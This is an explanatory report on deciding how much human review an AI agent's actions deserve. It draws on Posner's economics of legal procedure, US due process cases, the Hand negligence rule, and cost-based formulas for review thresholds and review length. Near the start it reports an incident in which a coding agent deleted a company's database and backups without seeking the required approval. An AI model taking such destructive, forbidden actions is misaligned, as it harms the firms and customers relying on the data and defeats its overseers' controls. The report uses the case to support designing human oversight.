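# How much human review an AI agent's action deserves: weighing the cost of errors against the cost of checking

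## The question, and how courts have answered it for legal procedures

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software, keep records and move money. Each company has to decide which actions a person will check, how closely, and whether to check before or after the agent acts. Checking takes people's time and delays the work, but leaving actions unchecked lets some mistakes through. How much human review an action deserves depends on how the harm from those mistakes compares with the time and delay of checking.

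Suppose a customer tells an online shop's complaints agent that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent prepares to refund $40. If the refund is a mistake, the shop loses about $40, and it may make several hundred refunds a day. Suppose instead that a coding agent runs into a fault during a repair and prepares to delete a database. The deletion is as quick to run as the refund, but a mistake could destroy the company's records.

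Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported one such deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a login credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the database and its backups. The agent was under a rule against running destructive commands without a user's explicit approval, but the founder, Jer Crane, said it did not ask for confirmation first. Rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane confirmed two days after the incident that the data had been restored. A person who saw the command beforehand would probably have needed less than a minute to refuse it, but reviewing every command the agent ran that week would have left them time for little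 else.

In this report, an action is one step in which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch information, for example by searching a database, from tools that change something, for example by sending an email or updating a customer's record. Using either kind of tool counts as an action here, because reading a confidential file can also do harm. Review is a person's check of an action. It is called an approval if it happens before the action takes effect and an audit if it happens afterwards.

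OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of instructions for developers, shows how an approval works in software. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run without cancelling the order. A person then approves or rejects the cancellation, and the agent continues from the saved state, even if the decision comes the next day. With an audit, the agent cancels the order without pausing, and someone checks the record later and reverses the cancellation if it was wrong and there is still time.

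Current guidance already ties review to what is at stake. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write or only read, whether anyone can reverse its effects, what account permissions it needs and how much money it can move. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends as a baseline no reviewer for read-only operations, one reviewer for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders. AWS leaves the degree of strictness to each company's risk policy. A company writing that policy needs a reason for where it draws the line. Judges have had to find such reasons for decades, because they must decide how much procedure the government owes a person before it takes something away.

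### Error costs and direct costs

*An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) divides the costs of a legal system into two kinds. Error costs are the losses that result when a court wrongly holds someone liable or wrongly lets someone off. Direct costs are the costs of running the system, which include the time of lawyers, judges, jurors, witnesses and the parties, as well as paper, courthouses and telephones. On this view, the aim of procedure is to minimize the sum of the two.

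A court should therefore accept some errors. Posner's example was that we would not want to spend one more dollar on procedure to cut error costs by 50 cents, or even by 99. Suppose a procedure costs $100 a case and leaves error costs averaging $60. Another safeguard, at $30 a case, would cut error costs to $40. The court should do without it, because although decisions would be more accurate, the total cost would rise from $160 to $170 a case.

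Court errors can harm people outside the case, because people act differently when they expect errors. Posner used accidents as an example. If a company must pay for every accident it causes, it will buy safety equipment until the next device would cost as much as the accidents it would prevent. If courts wrongly excuse the company in one case out of five, it expects to pay for only 80% of the damage, so it buys less equipment and more people get hurt. Making the company pay for accidents that somebody invented doesn't offset this, because no equipment would have prevented them.

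Posner thought the framework would work equally well where a law aims to transfer wealth or reach some other noneconomic goal, provided that one can in principle put a price on failing to apply the law where it should apply. That condition matters a great deal in one of his own examples, deportation, because few people would agree on the price of wrongly deporting someone.

Lawyers were then arguing about whether a person should get a hearing resembling a trial when a government agency wants to deport them, revoke their licence or withdraw their security clearance. Posner complained that the discussion relied on "a purely visceral sense of fairness" or on whether the law labelled the sanction a penalty. He proposed asking how much error costs would rise without the hearing. Error cost is the probability of an error multiplied by the cost if one occurs. The probability is likely to be high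 if the case depends on the kind of fact that a trial is good at establishing. The cost is high if the sanction harms the person severely, whether or not the law calls it a penalty. One then compares the increase in error costs with the direct cost of the hearing, which Posner expected would often be low.

Suppose an agency wrongly revokes a licence in 10% of cases without a hearing and in 4% with one, and that a licence is worth $50,000 to its holder. The hearing saves 6% of $50,000, or an average of $3,000 a case, so it is worth holding if it costs less than that. For a permit worth $100, the same gain in accuracy saves an average of $6 a case.

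Posner acknowledged that people spend more on lawyers and evidence when more is at stake, which makes errors rarer, so total error costs could be lower in a class of big cases than in a class of small ones. He did not think this weakened the argument for hearings in big cases, because someone who gets no hearing has nothing to spend the money on. He also warned that inquiries into such figures "will rarely yield better than crude approximations", but defended them as a way of asking the right questions.

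### Welfare and disability benefits

The US Supreme Court was weighing the same things before Posner wrote, though not in his terms. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and under this rule the Court treats a benefit that a statute entitles someone to as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court considered what process is due and when.

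Twenty New York City residents had sued, fourteen of them on a federally assisted programme for families with children and six on the state's general relief. The city had stopped their payments or was about to. It cut off one of them, Juan DeJesus, for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient had to discuss them with the recipient, then persuade a supervisor that payments should stop. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and to send in a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing before an independent officer, with oral evidence and cross-examination, only after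 payments had stopped. Those who won received back payment.

Everyone accepted that recipients should get a hearing at some point, but they disagreed about whether it had to come before the money stopped. The Court held, by five votes to three, that it did, because someone wrongly cut off from welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that a person who has to spend each day finding food is in a poor position to fight a welfare office, so wrongly stopping the money also makes the error less likely to be corrected at a later hearing.

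New York had argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money, and that holding hearings only afterwards meant fewer hearings, since most people accepted a cut-off without protest. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It thought the state could limit the expense with quick hearings and better use of staff, and that the remaining expense did not outweigh the recipient's need.

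The Court also kept the required hearing small. The recipient had to get notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question the witnesses against him, a lawyer if he could find one, and an impartial official who would state the grounds for the decision. The Court did not ask for a complete record or a formal opinion, because the full hearing would still follow. It required that recipients be allowed to speak because many lacked the schooling to argue in writing, and because they could not adjust a written statement to address what seemed to be troubling the official. Both choices fit Posner's scheme quite well, since each element is kept or dropped according to how much it would add to the accuracy of this particular decision.

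Justice Hugo Black dissented. More than nine million Americans were receiving public assistance, and the rolls changed constantly. He objected that the government would now have to keep paying people its own officials believed were ineligible, many of whom could never pay the money back. He also objected to the majority's method of balancing interests, because its opinion did not indicate how the Court would strike the balance in later cases.

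In the next important balancing case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. It ruled six to two on 24 February 1976 that the government could stop disability benefits without holding a hearing first. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the opinion, gives the history. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability was over, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point about his back and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency made its decision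 final, and his benefits ended that July. He could have asked for reconsideration, then a hearing, then court review, but he sued instead, relying entirely on *Goldberg*, and won in both lower courts.

In reversing them, Justice Lewis Powell set out three factors that courts have used ever since. The first is the private interest that the official action will affect. The second is the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional procedure would require.

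On the private interest, the Court reasoned that disability benefits go to workers who can no longer work, whatever their means, while welfare goes only to people who have nothing else. A family that loses disability benefits may have savings, a spouse's wages or a pension, and can turn to other public programmes if it falls below subsistence. The Court conceded that one could overstate this difference from *Goldberg*, and that the hardship might be significant. A person too disabled to work cannot take a temporary job while waiting, and the wait from cut-off to a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Families of disabled workers had a median income of $2,836 in 1965 and median liquid assets of $940.

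The evidence probably did more to separate the cases. Whether a person is still disabled depends mostly on reports from doctors who have examined them, backed by X-rays and laboratory tests, and doctors can put their findings in writing. Whether a family still qualifies for welfare may depend on whom an official believes. A hearing is much more useful for testing whether a witness is truthful than for reading an X-ray. The disability procedure also gave recipients a detailed questionnaire, access through a representative to everything in the file, and a chance to answer the agency's tentative reasons before benefits were cut off, so a hearing would have added less. The parties disputed how often appeals reversed the agency, but the Court gave those figures little weight. Some individual cases would no doubt depend on somebody's honesty, but Powell wrote that procedural rules should follow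 the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

The Court also considered the cost of the hearings and of the benefits the government would pay while people waited for them. Anyone who could keep receiving benefits by asking for a hearing would have good reason to ask. The parties' estimates varied widely, and the Court chose none of them, saying only that the burden would not be insubstantial. It noted that cost alone could not settle the matter, but also that money spent protecting people who were probably ineligible might leave less for those who were eligible.

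*Mathews* therefore lists what a judge should weigh but gives no figures for any of it. The answers it produces can also go out of date. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that *Goldberg* may need reweighing because the facts about welfare have changed: the 1996 federal welfare law gave agencies strong incentives to reduce the number of recipients, more recipients now have jobs that they put at risk by attending a hearing, legal aid has shrunk, and some agencies end benefits based on automated decisions that are hard to challenge.

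### Towed cars and parking tickets

In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, Posner (1982), by then a federal appeals judge, wrote the *Mathews* factors as arithmetic. Milwaukee towed illegally parked cars and charged the owner $50 for removal and storage. Owners argued that, except in an emergency, the city had to give them notice and a hearing before it towed. Posner defined the benefit of a safeguard as the value of the property at stake multiplied by the probability that a government error will destroy that value if the safeguard is missing. A court can then compare that benefit with the cost of the safeguard. "Quantification will rarely be possible," he wrote, but he thought the mathematical form might help people to think.

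Both terms of the product, the loss from an error and the chance of one, were small. The owner stood to lose only the use of the car for a few hours. Lawyers told the court about one man who had waited two months because the authorities mislaid his car after towing it, but nobody suggested that the car had been legally parked, so a hearing beforehand would not have helped him. He needed a better procedure after the tow. Errors were rare because a police officer can generally see whether a car is illegally parked.

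When a car was illegally parked, the city could not reach an absent owner and hold a hearing while the car stood at the kerb, and an owner who did get word would simply drive off. Requiring a hearing first would therefore have prohibited towing these cars. Besides the administrative expense, the city would have lost everything that towing them achieved, including the deterrence of violations. Owners of abandoned cars were not about to move them, and the city had stopped resisting advance notice for those cars because it found that notice would not be hard to give. Owners of illegally parked cars got their safeguards afterwards: a notice in the post within 24 hours, an informal hearing within one business day, and a fresh review by the municipal court if they wanted it.

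*Sutton* also shows that sorting cases by whether they need a hearing is itself a burden. The trial judge had wanted hearings before all tows except emergency ones and tried to sort Milwaukee's parking rules accordingly. The judge counted blocking a private driveway as an emergency, but not blocking a loading zone. Posner thought that the city would have to rewrite its parking code or leave traffic officers to make constitutional judgments on the street, and that this was too much trouble for such slight interests.

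Fifteen years later, Posner (1997) put numbers into the scheme in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, another parking case. Chicago had taken parking tickets out of the criminal courts in 1990. Under the new system the ticket served as evidence, a driver could contest it by post or in person, and a private lawyer whom the city paid $35 an hour decided the case. The officer who wrote the ticket did not normally attend. Drivers sued, claiming among other things a right to cross-examine the officer. Posner acknowledged that not every scholar or judge likes cost-benefit analysis of due process, but he did one, using some figures from the case and others he made up for the purpose.

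| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets issued in a year | 4 million | Reported at oral argument, uncontradicted |
| Tickets that drivers contest | 5%, or 200,000 | Reported at oral argument |
| Contests in person, needing a hearing | A third of those, or 67,000 | Reported at oral argument |
| Size of a fine | $10 to $100 | Known from the city's system |
| Average fine | $55 | Midpoint of that range |
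| Hearings if officers had to attend | 134,000 | Supposed |
| Hearings at which an officer appears | Half, or 67,000 | Supposed |
| Officer's time for each appearance | 2 hours | Supposed |
| Wrong findings against drivers, officer absent | 5% | Supposed |
| Wrong findings against drivers, officer present | 2.5% | Supposed |

The reason for assuming that hearings would double is that police officers often miss hearings on moving violations, and a driver who expects the officer to be absent has more reason to contest a ticket. If hearings double to 134,000 a year and officers attend half of them, at two hours each, that takes 134,000 police hours, or the full working time of 67 officers at 2,000 hours apiece. The city would also need more hearing officers, because each hearing would take longer. And some drivers who had parked illegally would get off because the police officer was absent.

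Innocent drivers would gain something in return. The officer's presence lowers the chance of a wrong finding by 2.5 percentage points, and a wrong finding costs the driver $55. The average saving is therefore $55 × 0.025, or $1.38 a hearing, for two hours of a police officer's time. Over the 67,000 hearings that officers would attend, drivers would save a total of about $92,000 a year, or some $1,400 for each officer the city took off the street. Posner called the calculations inexact, "to say the least", and thought the answer fairly obvious without them.

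The result depends very little on the invented error rates. The opinion gives no figure for police pay, but at the hearing officers' rate of $35 an hour, two hours cost $70. That is more than the average fine, so the officer's attendance would fail the test even if it prevented a wrong finding in every hearing. The treatment of harm matters more. The calculation counts only the fine, although elsewhere in the opinion Posner mentions drivers' indignation at fines they do not deserve and observes that if the city fined people at random, they might as well park illegally. The second remark repeats the 1973 argument about accidents, that errors change how people behave. Posner counted the deterrence lost when guilty drivers escape but not when innocent ones pay. That omission is larger than any likely mistake in the 5% figure, but correcting it would probably not have changed the result, since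 at a reduction of 2.5 percentage points each wrong finding would have to do $2,800 worth of harm to justify $70 of police time.

Drivers might still get to question the officer who wrote the ticket, because the hearing officer could summon that officer. Posner considered this adequate protection for the occasional case where fairness depended on questioning the officer. Chicago could therefore leave this expensive safeguard out of ordinary hearings and use it only when needed.

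### The same quantities in the review of agents

Each thing the courts weighed has a counterpart in deciding whether a person should check an agent's action. Error cost becomes the expected loss from wrong actions, which is the chance of an error times the harm it does. Direct cost becomes the cost of running the review, including people's time and the delay. The factors in *Mathews* break these two costs down further, and the parking case has an example of each factor.

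| What the court weighed | Quantity in the review of agents | In the Chicago hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest affected | Harm (H): the loss if a wrong action goes through | $55 |
| Risk of error under existing procedures | Error probability (p): the chance that a proposed action is wrong | 5% |
| Probable value of a further safeguard | Catch rate (d): the share of wrong actions that a review stops or corrects | Half |
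| Burden on the government | Review cost (c): the direct cost of reviewing one action | 2 hours of an officer's time |

The benefit of a safeguard depends on its catch rate, the share of errors it prevents. In *Sutton*, Posner multiplied the value of the property by the probability of error without the safeguard, which gives the right benefit only if the safeguard prevents every error. For the parking hearings in *Van Harken*, that method would have given 5% of $55, or $2.75. There he instead used the fall in the error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, and got half as much. The mistake was harmless in *Sutton* because the benefit was tiny either way. It would matter a good deal for an AI agent, because a reviewer who glances at a refund and clicks "approve" may catch far fewer than half of the wrong ones.

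A hearing before the government acts corresponds to approving an agent's action in advance, and a hearing afterwards corresponds to an audit. Welfare recipients got a hearing before their benefits were cut off because the harm of a wrong decision began at once and a later hearing could not undo it. Deleting a database that has no surviving backup is a similar case. Owners of towed cars got a hearing afterwards because they lost little in the meantime and a hearing in advance would have defeated the purpose of the tow. Similarly, if an agent has to wait for approval before it blocks a suspicious login or cancels a fraudulent payment that is seconds from clearing, there may be nothing left to protect. The cost of review includes the harm from such delays, which can be much larger than the reviewer's pay.

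A safeguard can also cause errors. In Chicago, guilty drivers would have gone free whenever an officer failed to appear. When reviewers check an agent's actions, the equivalent error is a false block, in which a reviewer stops a good action, such as a refund owed to the customer with the broken lamp.

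## A rule for deciding whether, and how long, to review one action

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent proposes an action and nobody reviews it. The company then expects to lose p × H, the chance that the action is wrong times the harm it would do. If someone does review it, that person stops a share d of wrong actions and misses the rest, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × H. The company also pays c for the review. Reviewing costs less in total when

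c + p × (1 − d) × H < p × H

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × H from both sides leaves

p × d × H > c

The left side is the cost of the errors that the review prevents. A company should review an action when that cost exceeds the cost of the review. This is Posner's test for whether to hold a hearing, with the catch rate added.

Three invented actions show how much the numbers matter. A support agent runs a database query to look up an order, with a 1% chance of fetching the wrong one and wasting $5 of an employee's time. The same agent proposes a $400 refund, with a 3% chance that the customer isn't entitled to it. A coding agent proposes to delete a database, with a 0.2% chance that the company still needs it and would lose $200,000. In all three cases, a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and a two-minute review catches 60% of errors, although real catch rates vary with the task and the reviewer.

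| Action | Chance of error (p) | Harm (H) | Expected loss without review | Errors averted by review | Cost of review (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | $0.03 | $2 |
| Refund | 3% | $400 | $12 | $7.20 | $2 |
| Database deletion | 0.2% | $200,000 | $400 | $240 | $2 |

Reviewing the query would cost $2 and save three cents. Even if half of such queries were wrong, a review would save only $1.50. The deletion is by far the most worth checking, even though it is the least likely of the three to be wrong.

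The p in the rule is the chance of error that remains after any automatic checks. If the shop installs software that compares each refund with the order record and cuts wrong refunds from 3% to 0.6%, a review prevents an average loss of only $1.44 and is no longer worth the $2 it costs.

H averages the different ways an action can go wrong, and it is sometimes better to separate them. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for a robot to decide whether to carry out, ask about or refuse an instruction, gives each kind of faulty instruction its own penalty. With the values in its worked example, the robot acts without asking only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds the sum of 18 times the probability that it is unsafe and smaller multiples of the probabilities of two other faults. A company can do the same for a refund by calculating p × H separately for a wrong amount and a wrong recipient,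 then adding the results.

The rule also applies to each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds, like the rule, that it is best to review either all or none of a stream of identical actions, but that reviewing only some can be best when errors spread from one action to the next.

### Why a single confidence threshold fails

Many designs send an action to a person whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level. Lonkar's work on software that reads invoices and bank statements explains why this is a poor rule. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, supposes that the software has read a field, such as an amount, with probability q of being correct. An error costs L, and r is the probability that the field is still wrong after a review. Accepting the field at once has an expected loss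 of (1 − q) × L, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is therefore better exactly when

q < 1 − r − c/L

This is the same rule in different symbols. The probability of being correct, q, is 1 − p, and L is H. An error remains after review if the field was wrong and the reviewer missed it, so r is p × (1 − d). Substituting these gives 1 − p < 1 − p × (1 − d) − c/H, which simplifies to p × d × H > c. Lonkar's version is useful when a company can measure how many errors remain in reviewed work but doesn't know how many the reviewers caught. It also covers reviewers who introduce errors of their own, which can make r larger than p. In that case, no review is worth having.

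Lonkar concludes that a universal confidence threshold "is not generally optimal", because the right level depends on the loss, the cost of review and the reviewer's effectiveness. A two-minute review is worthwhile if confidence is below about 99.2% for the refund, 99.998% for the deletion and 33% for the query.

No single confidence threshold sorts the three actions correctly, even if the agent's confidence is perfectly accurate. With a threshold of 98%, the refund goes to a reviewer because the agent is only 97% sure of it, but the deletion goes ahead without review because the agent is 99.8% sure. Raising the threshold to 99.9% sends the deletion to a reviewer, but it also sends every query, at a net loss of $1.97 each. If the company runs more than about 120 queries for each deletion, those losses exceed the $238 it gains from reviewing the deletion.

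Any threshold worked out from costs depends on the stakes. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), an agent that answers medical questions by querying a database earns one point for a correct answer, loses a set number of points for a wrong one, and earns nothing for withholding an answer to an answerable question. If a wrong answer loses one point, the agent should answer when it is at least 50% likely to be right. The required confidence rises to 80% if a wrong answer loses four points, and to 90% if it loses nine. In general, if a wrong answer loses λ points, the required confidence is λ/(1 + λ), a formula that goes back to a rule Chow published in 1970.

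*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) instead chose the threshold from validation data, varying the cost of an error from 0.5 to 20 times the cost of deferring to a fallback. The best policy was to accept every prediction at the lowest ratio and to defer often at the highest. When an error costs less than deferring, no amount of doubt can justify deferring. Likewise, under the review rule, no amount of doubt can justify a review when d × H is below c.

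Designers often add other conditions to the threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate to a person if its confidence is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the action's cost exceeds a spending limit. This is an improvement, because the list would catch the database deletion. But each condition depends on only one quantity, so an action that is moderately risky and moderately expensive can pass all of them. With a 95% confidence threshold and a $500 limit, the $400 refund goes through without review, although a review would save $5.20 on average after subtracting its own cost. And because sending an email is on the irreversible list, a person would have to approve an email with a 1% chance of a $10 mistake, even though the review would prevent an average loss of only six cents.

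In at least one set of experiments, comparing benefit with effort directly worked better than tuning a threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate how much a clarifying question would improve their decision and ask it only if that improvement outweighed the effort for the user. This method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with the largest gains where questions demanded a lot of effort. An agent deciding whether to request a reviewer's approval has to make the same comparison, although approving an action differs from answering a question.

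### False blocks and delay

In the simple rule, reviewers miss errors but never stop a good action. Let f be the share of good actions that they wrongly stop, and v the loss each time they do. Since an action is good with probability 1 − p, false blocks add (1 − p) × f × v to the cost of a review, and the rule becomes

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × v

Suppose reviewers wrongly stop 5% of good refunds, and each false block costs the shop $30 in further calls and lost goodwill. Out of 100 refunds, three are wrong and 97 are good, so the reviewers catch about two wrong refunds and block about five good ones. Review is still worthwhile because a wrong refund costs much more than a false block. False blocks raise the average cost of a review from $2 to $3.46, but each review prevents an average of $7.20 in losses from wrong refunds. False blocks also raise the minimum chance of error that justifies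 review, from 0.83% to 1.45%.

The cost of a review, c, includes delay as well as the reviewer's time. If a refund has to wait overnight for approval and the wait costs the shop $5 in complaints, the review costs $8.46 in total and the shop should skip it. With these figures, the shop should skip any review whose delay costs more than about $3.75. Interruption also adds to c if reviewers have to stop other work each time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that decide when to step in, counts interruption separately from the burden of answering a question. It also notes that earlier interface designers were already comparing the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

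Whoever sets the review policy may overlook how review burdens other people. In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a personal cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. The passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would deprive patients of $480 worth of care. The full cost is $530, so the driver should not slow down, even though it looks worthwhile when only the driver's own cost is counted. A department can likewise underestimate the burden of its approval queue because customers do most of the waiting.

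The shop could avoid the delay by paying refunds at once and auditing them the next day. The catch rate would then be lower, because finding a wrong refund doesn't always bring the money back. If the auditor finds 60% of wrong refunds and the shop recovers half of those, d is 30% and each audit averts $3.60. Leaving false blocks aside, approval in advance averts $3.60 more than an audit, so it is better only if the delay costs less than $3.60.

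A company can also forbid an action without reviewing it. Doctors who suspect tuberculosis have similar choices. They can leave the patient untreated, order a test or start treatment immediately. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard analysis, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. The test is useful only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor would withhold treatment even after a positive result, and above the upper one, the doctor would treat even after a negative result.

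For an agent's action, being wrong takes the place of having the disease, and blocking takes the place of treatment. The test's sensitivity corresponds to d and its rate of false positives to f. Adding the cost of review to the medical formulas gives a range of p in which review is the cheapest option:

from (c + f × v) / (d × H + f × v)

to ((1 − f) × v − c) / ((1 − f) × v + (1 − d) × H)

For the refund, this range runs from 1.45% to about 14%. If the chance of error is above 14%, the shop does better to refuse automatically than to rely on a reviewer who misses 40% of wrong refunds. A higher c raises the bottom of the range and lowers the top, and a high enough c eliminates the range. de Rooij and colleagues make the same point about tests that are expensive or harmful.

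A two-minute review of the database deletion reduces the expected loss from $400 to $160. Including the $2 cost of the review, the deletion still costs the company $162 on average. If deleting the database would save $50 in storage fees, the company should forbid it. A company that asked only whether to review the deletion would miss this, because spending $2 to reduce the expected loss by $240 is clearly better than letting the deletion run unchecked.

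Agent software often sorts actions into these three groups already. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that blocks some actions unconditionally, approves others automatically and sends the rest to a person. The designer classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Both criteria concern H, so the designer also needs an estimate of p to apply the rule.

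### How long a review should take

So far every review has taken two minutes, but a reviewer could glance at the refund and study the deletion for 15 minutes. How long a review is worth continuing depends on how quickly the reviewer finds more errors with extra time.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) work out the answer in *Queue & AI*, as part of a mathematical model of teams that check AI-drafted work. They assume that a reviewer catches the same share of the remaining errors in each additional minute. After t minutes, the reviewer has caught a fraction 1 − e^(−kt) of all errors, where k measures the reviewer's skill. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors in two minutes, k is 0.458, and the number of remaining errors halves about every minute and a half.

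With w as the price of a reviewer's minute, which is above the wage when other work is waiting, the total cost of a t-minute review is

w × t + p × H × e^(−kt)

The first term is the reviewer's time and the second is the expected loss from errors that get through. One more minute costs w, and at time t it reduces the expected loss at a rate of k × p × H × e^(−kt). The reviewer should continue until the two are equal, which happens at

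t = (1/k) × ln(k × p × H / w)

If k × p × H is less than w, even the first moment of review costs more than it saves, so the best review time is zero.

| Action | Best length | Errors caught | Expected loss left | Total cost at best length | Total cost with two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | None | None | $0.05 | $0.05 | $2.02 |
| Refund | 3.7 minutes | 82% | $2.18 | $5.90 | $6.80 |
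| Database deletion | 11.4 minutes | 99.5% | $2.18 | $13.56 | $162 |

The longer review cuts the deletion's total cost from $162 to less than $14, so a deletion that saves $50 in storage fees is now worth doing. Giving the refund the same 11.4 minutes would cost $11.44 in total, only slightly less than the $12 expected loss with no review.

The expected loss of the deletion is 33 times that of the refund, yet the best review is only three times as long. Both reviews should stop when the remaining expected loss reaches $2.18, which is w/k, because until then another minute of review saves more than it costs. Every minute and a half of review halves the expected loss, so reaching $2.18 takes about two and a half halvings from the refund's $12 and seven and a half from the deletion's $400. The review time therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes, and doubling them adds a minute and a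 half whatever they were to begin with. If the database were worth $2 million, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on the deletion.

Doubling w has the opposite effect, shortening every review by a minute and a half. Reviewers may also get worse as their workload grows, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the best escalation threshold depend on how much they have already been asked to check.

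Allowing short reviews also changes which actions deserve any review. A two-minute review is worthwhile only if the expected loss is above $3.33. If the reviewer can stop at any time, that threshold falls to $2.18. An action with an expected loss of $3 then deserves about 40 seconds of review.

All of this assumes a curve in which a long enough review finds every error, which is doubtful. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a version in which some share of errors can't be caught. If that share is 10% and k is unchanged, each review should be only about 14 seconds shorter, but the remaining loss for the deletion rises from $2.18 to about $42. No amount of review would remove the $40 that comes from uncatchable errors, so the company would have to make a backup or find some other protection.

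Errors may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose the share of errors that escape after t minutes is 1/(1 + 0.75t). A two-minute review still catches 60% of errors, so a company that had measured only two-minute reviews could not tell this curve from the exponential one. With this curve, the best review length grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. It falls to 2.7 minutes for the refund and rises to nearly 22 minutes for the deletion. A company that wrongly relied on the exponential curve would stop reviewing the deletion after 11.4 minutes, expecting $2 of risk to remain when $42 would. To choose the length of its most important reviews, a company therefore needs to know how many errors long reviews catch.

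In some reviews, the reviewer can't find any errors until they have opened the right records and understood the case. If this preparation takes less than about six minutes for the refund, the reviewer should do it and then check for another 3.7 minutes. If it takes longer, the reviewer shouldn't start. At that threshold, the best total review time drops straight from nearly ten minutes to zero.

Bartolucci and Vivo point out two further simplifications. They treat an error as equally harmful however long the review was, but careful reviewers may find the worst errors first, which would make later minutes worth less than the formula implies. They also assume that nobody tries to get past the reviewer. A fraudster who learns that the shop never checks refunds below a certain amount will ask for slightly less. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random, so that small requests might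 be inspected too.

### The same comparison in negligence law

American courts have long used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless. The best-known version is in Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. Men from a tug adjusted the barge's lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

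Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking loose depends on the probability that it will (P), the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for not taking those precautions if B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. It bore none of the damage from the collision, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee. The bargee's catch rate as a safeguard was about zero for the collision and close to one for the sinking.

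Hand also refused to set a general rule about when a bargee must be aboard. He reasoned that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". A company that picks one confidence threshold for all its agents' actions similarly ignores how the danger varies with the circumstances.

Taken literally, B < P × L assumes that the precaution always works, which is also the flaw in Posner's formula in *Sutton*. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) corrects this by comparing the precaution's cost with the reduction in expected loss. If a railway has a 50% chance each year of setting fire to crops and causing $200,000 of damage, and spark arresters would reduce that chance to 30%, they are worth $40,000 a year. The railway should install them at $35,000 but not at $50,000. The literal formula would require them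 at either price, because P × L is $100,000. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) makes the same correction, multiplying the loss by the change in its probability when a precaution only partly prevents accidents.

Pandya also shows that two precautions can be worthwhile together when neither is worthwhile alone. In his example, spark arresters cost $50,000 and save $40,000, and a water tank costs $15,000 and saves $12,500, but the pair costs $65,000 and saves $89,500. Audits and backups can work this way. An auditor who discovers a wrongful deletion can do little without a backup, and a backup is of little use if it expires before anyone notices the mistake.

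Feldman and Kim distinguish Hand's test, which treats care as a yes-or-no choice (the bargee is either aboard or not), from later economic models in which people choose how much care to take. The fixed two-minute review is likewise a yes-or-no choice, while the formula for length sets how much review to do. Feldman and Kim also find that Hand's rule can encourage wasteful precautions when either of two parties could prevent an accident. If the tug's crew secure the barge properly, the owner gains nothing by paying a bargee to watch it. Human review can be similarly wasteful when an automatic check would have stopped the error.

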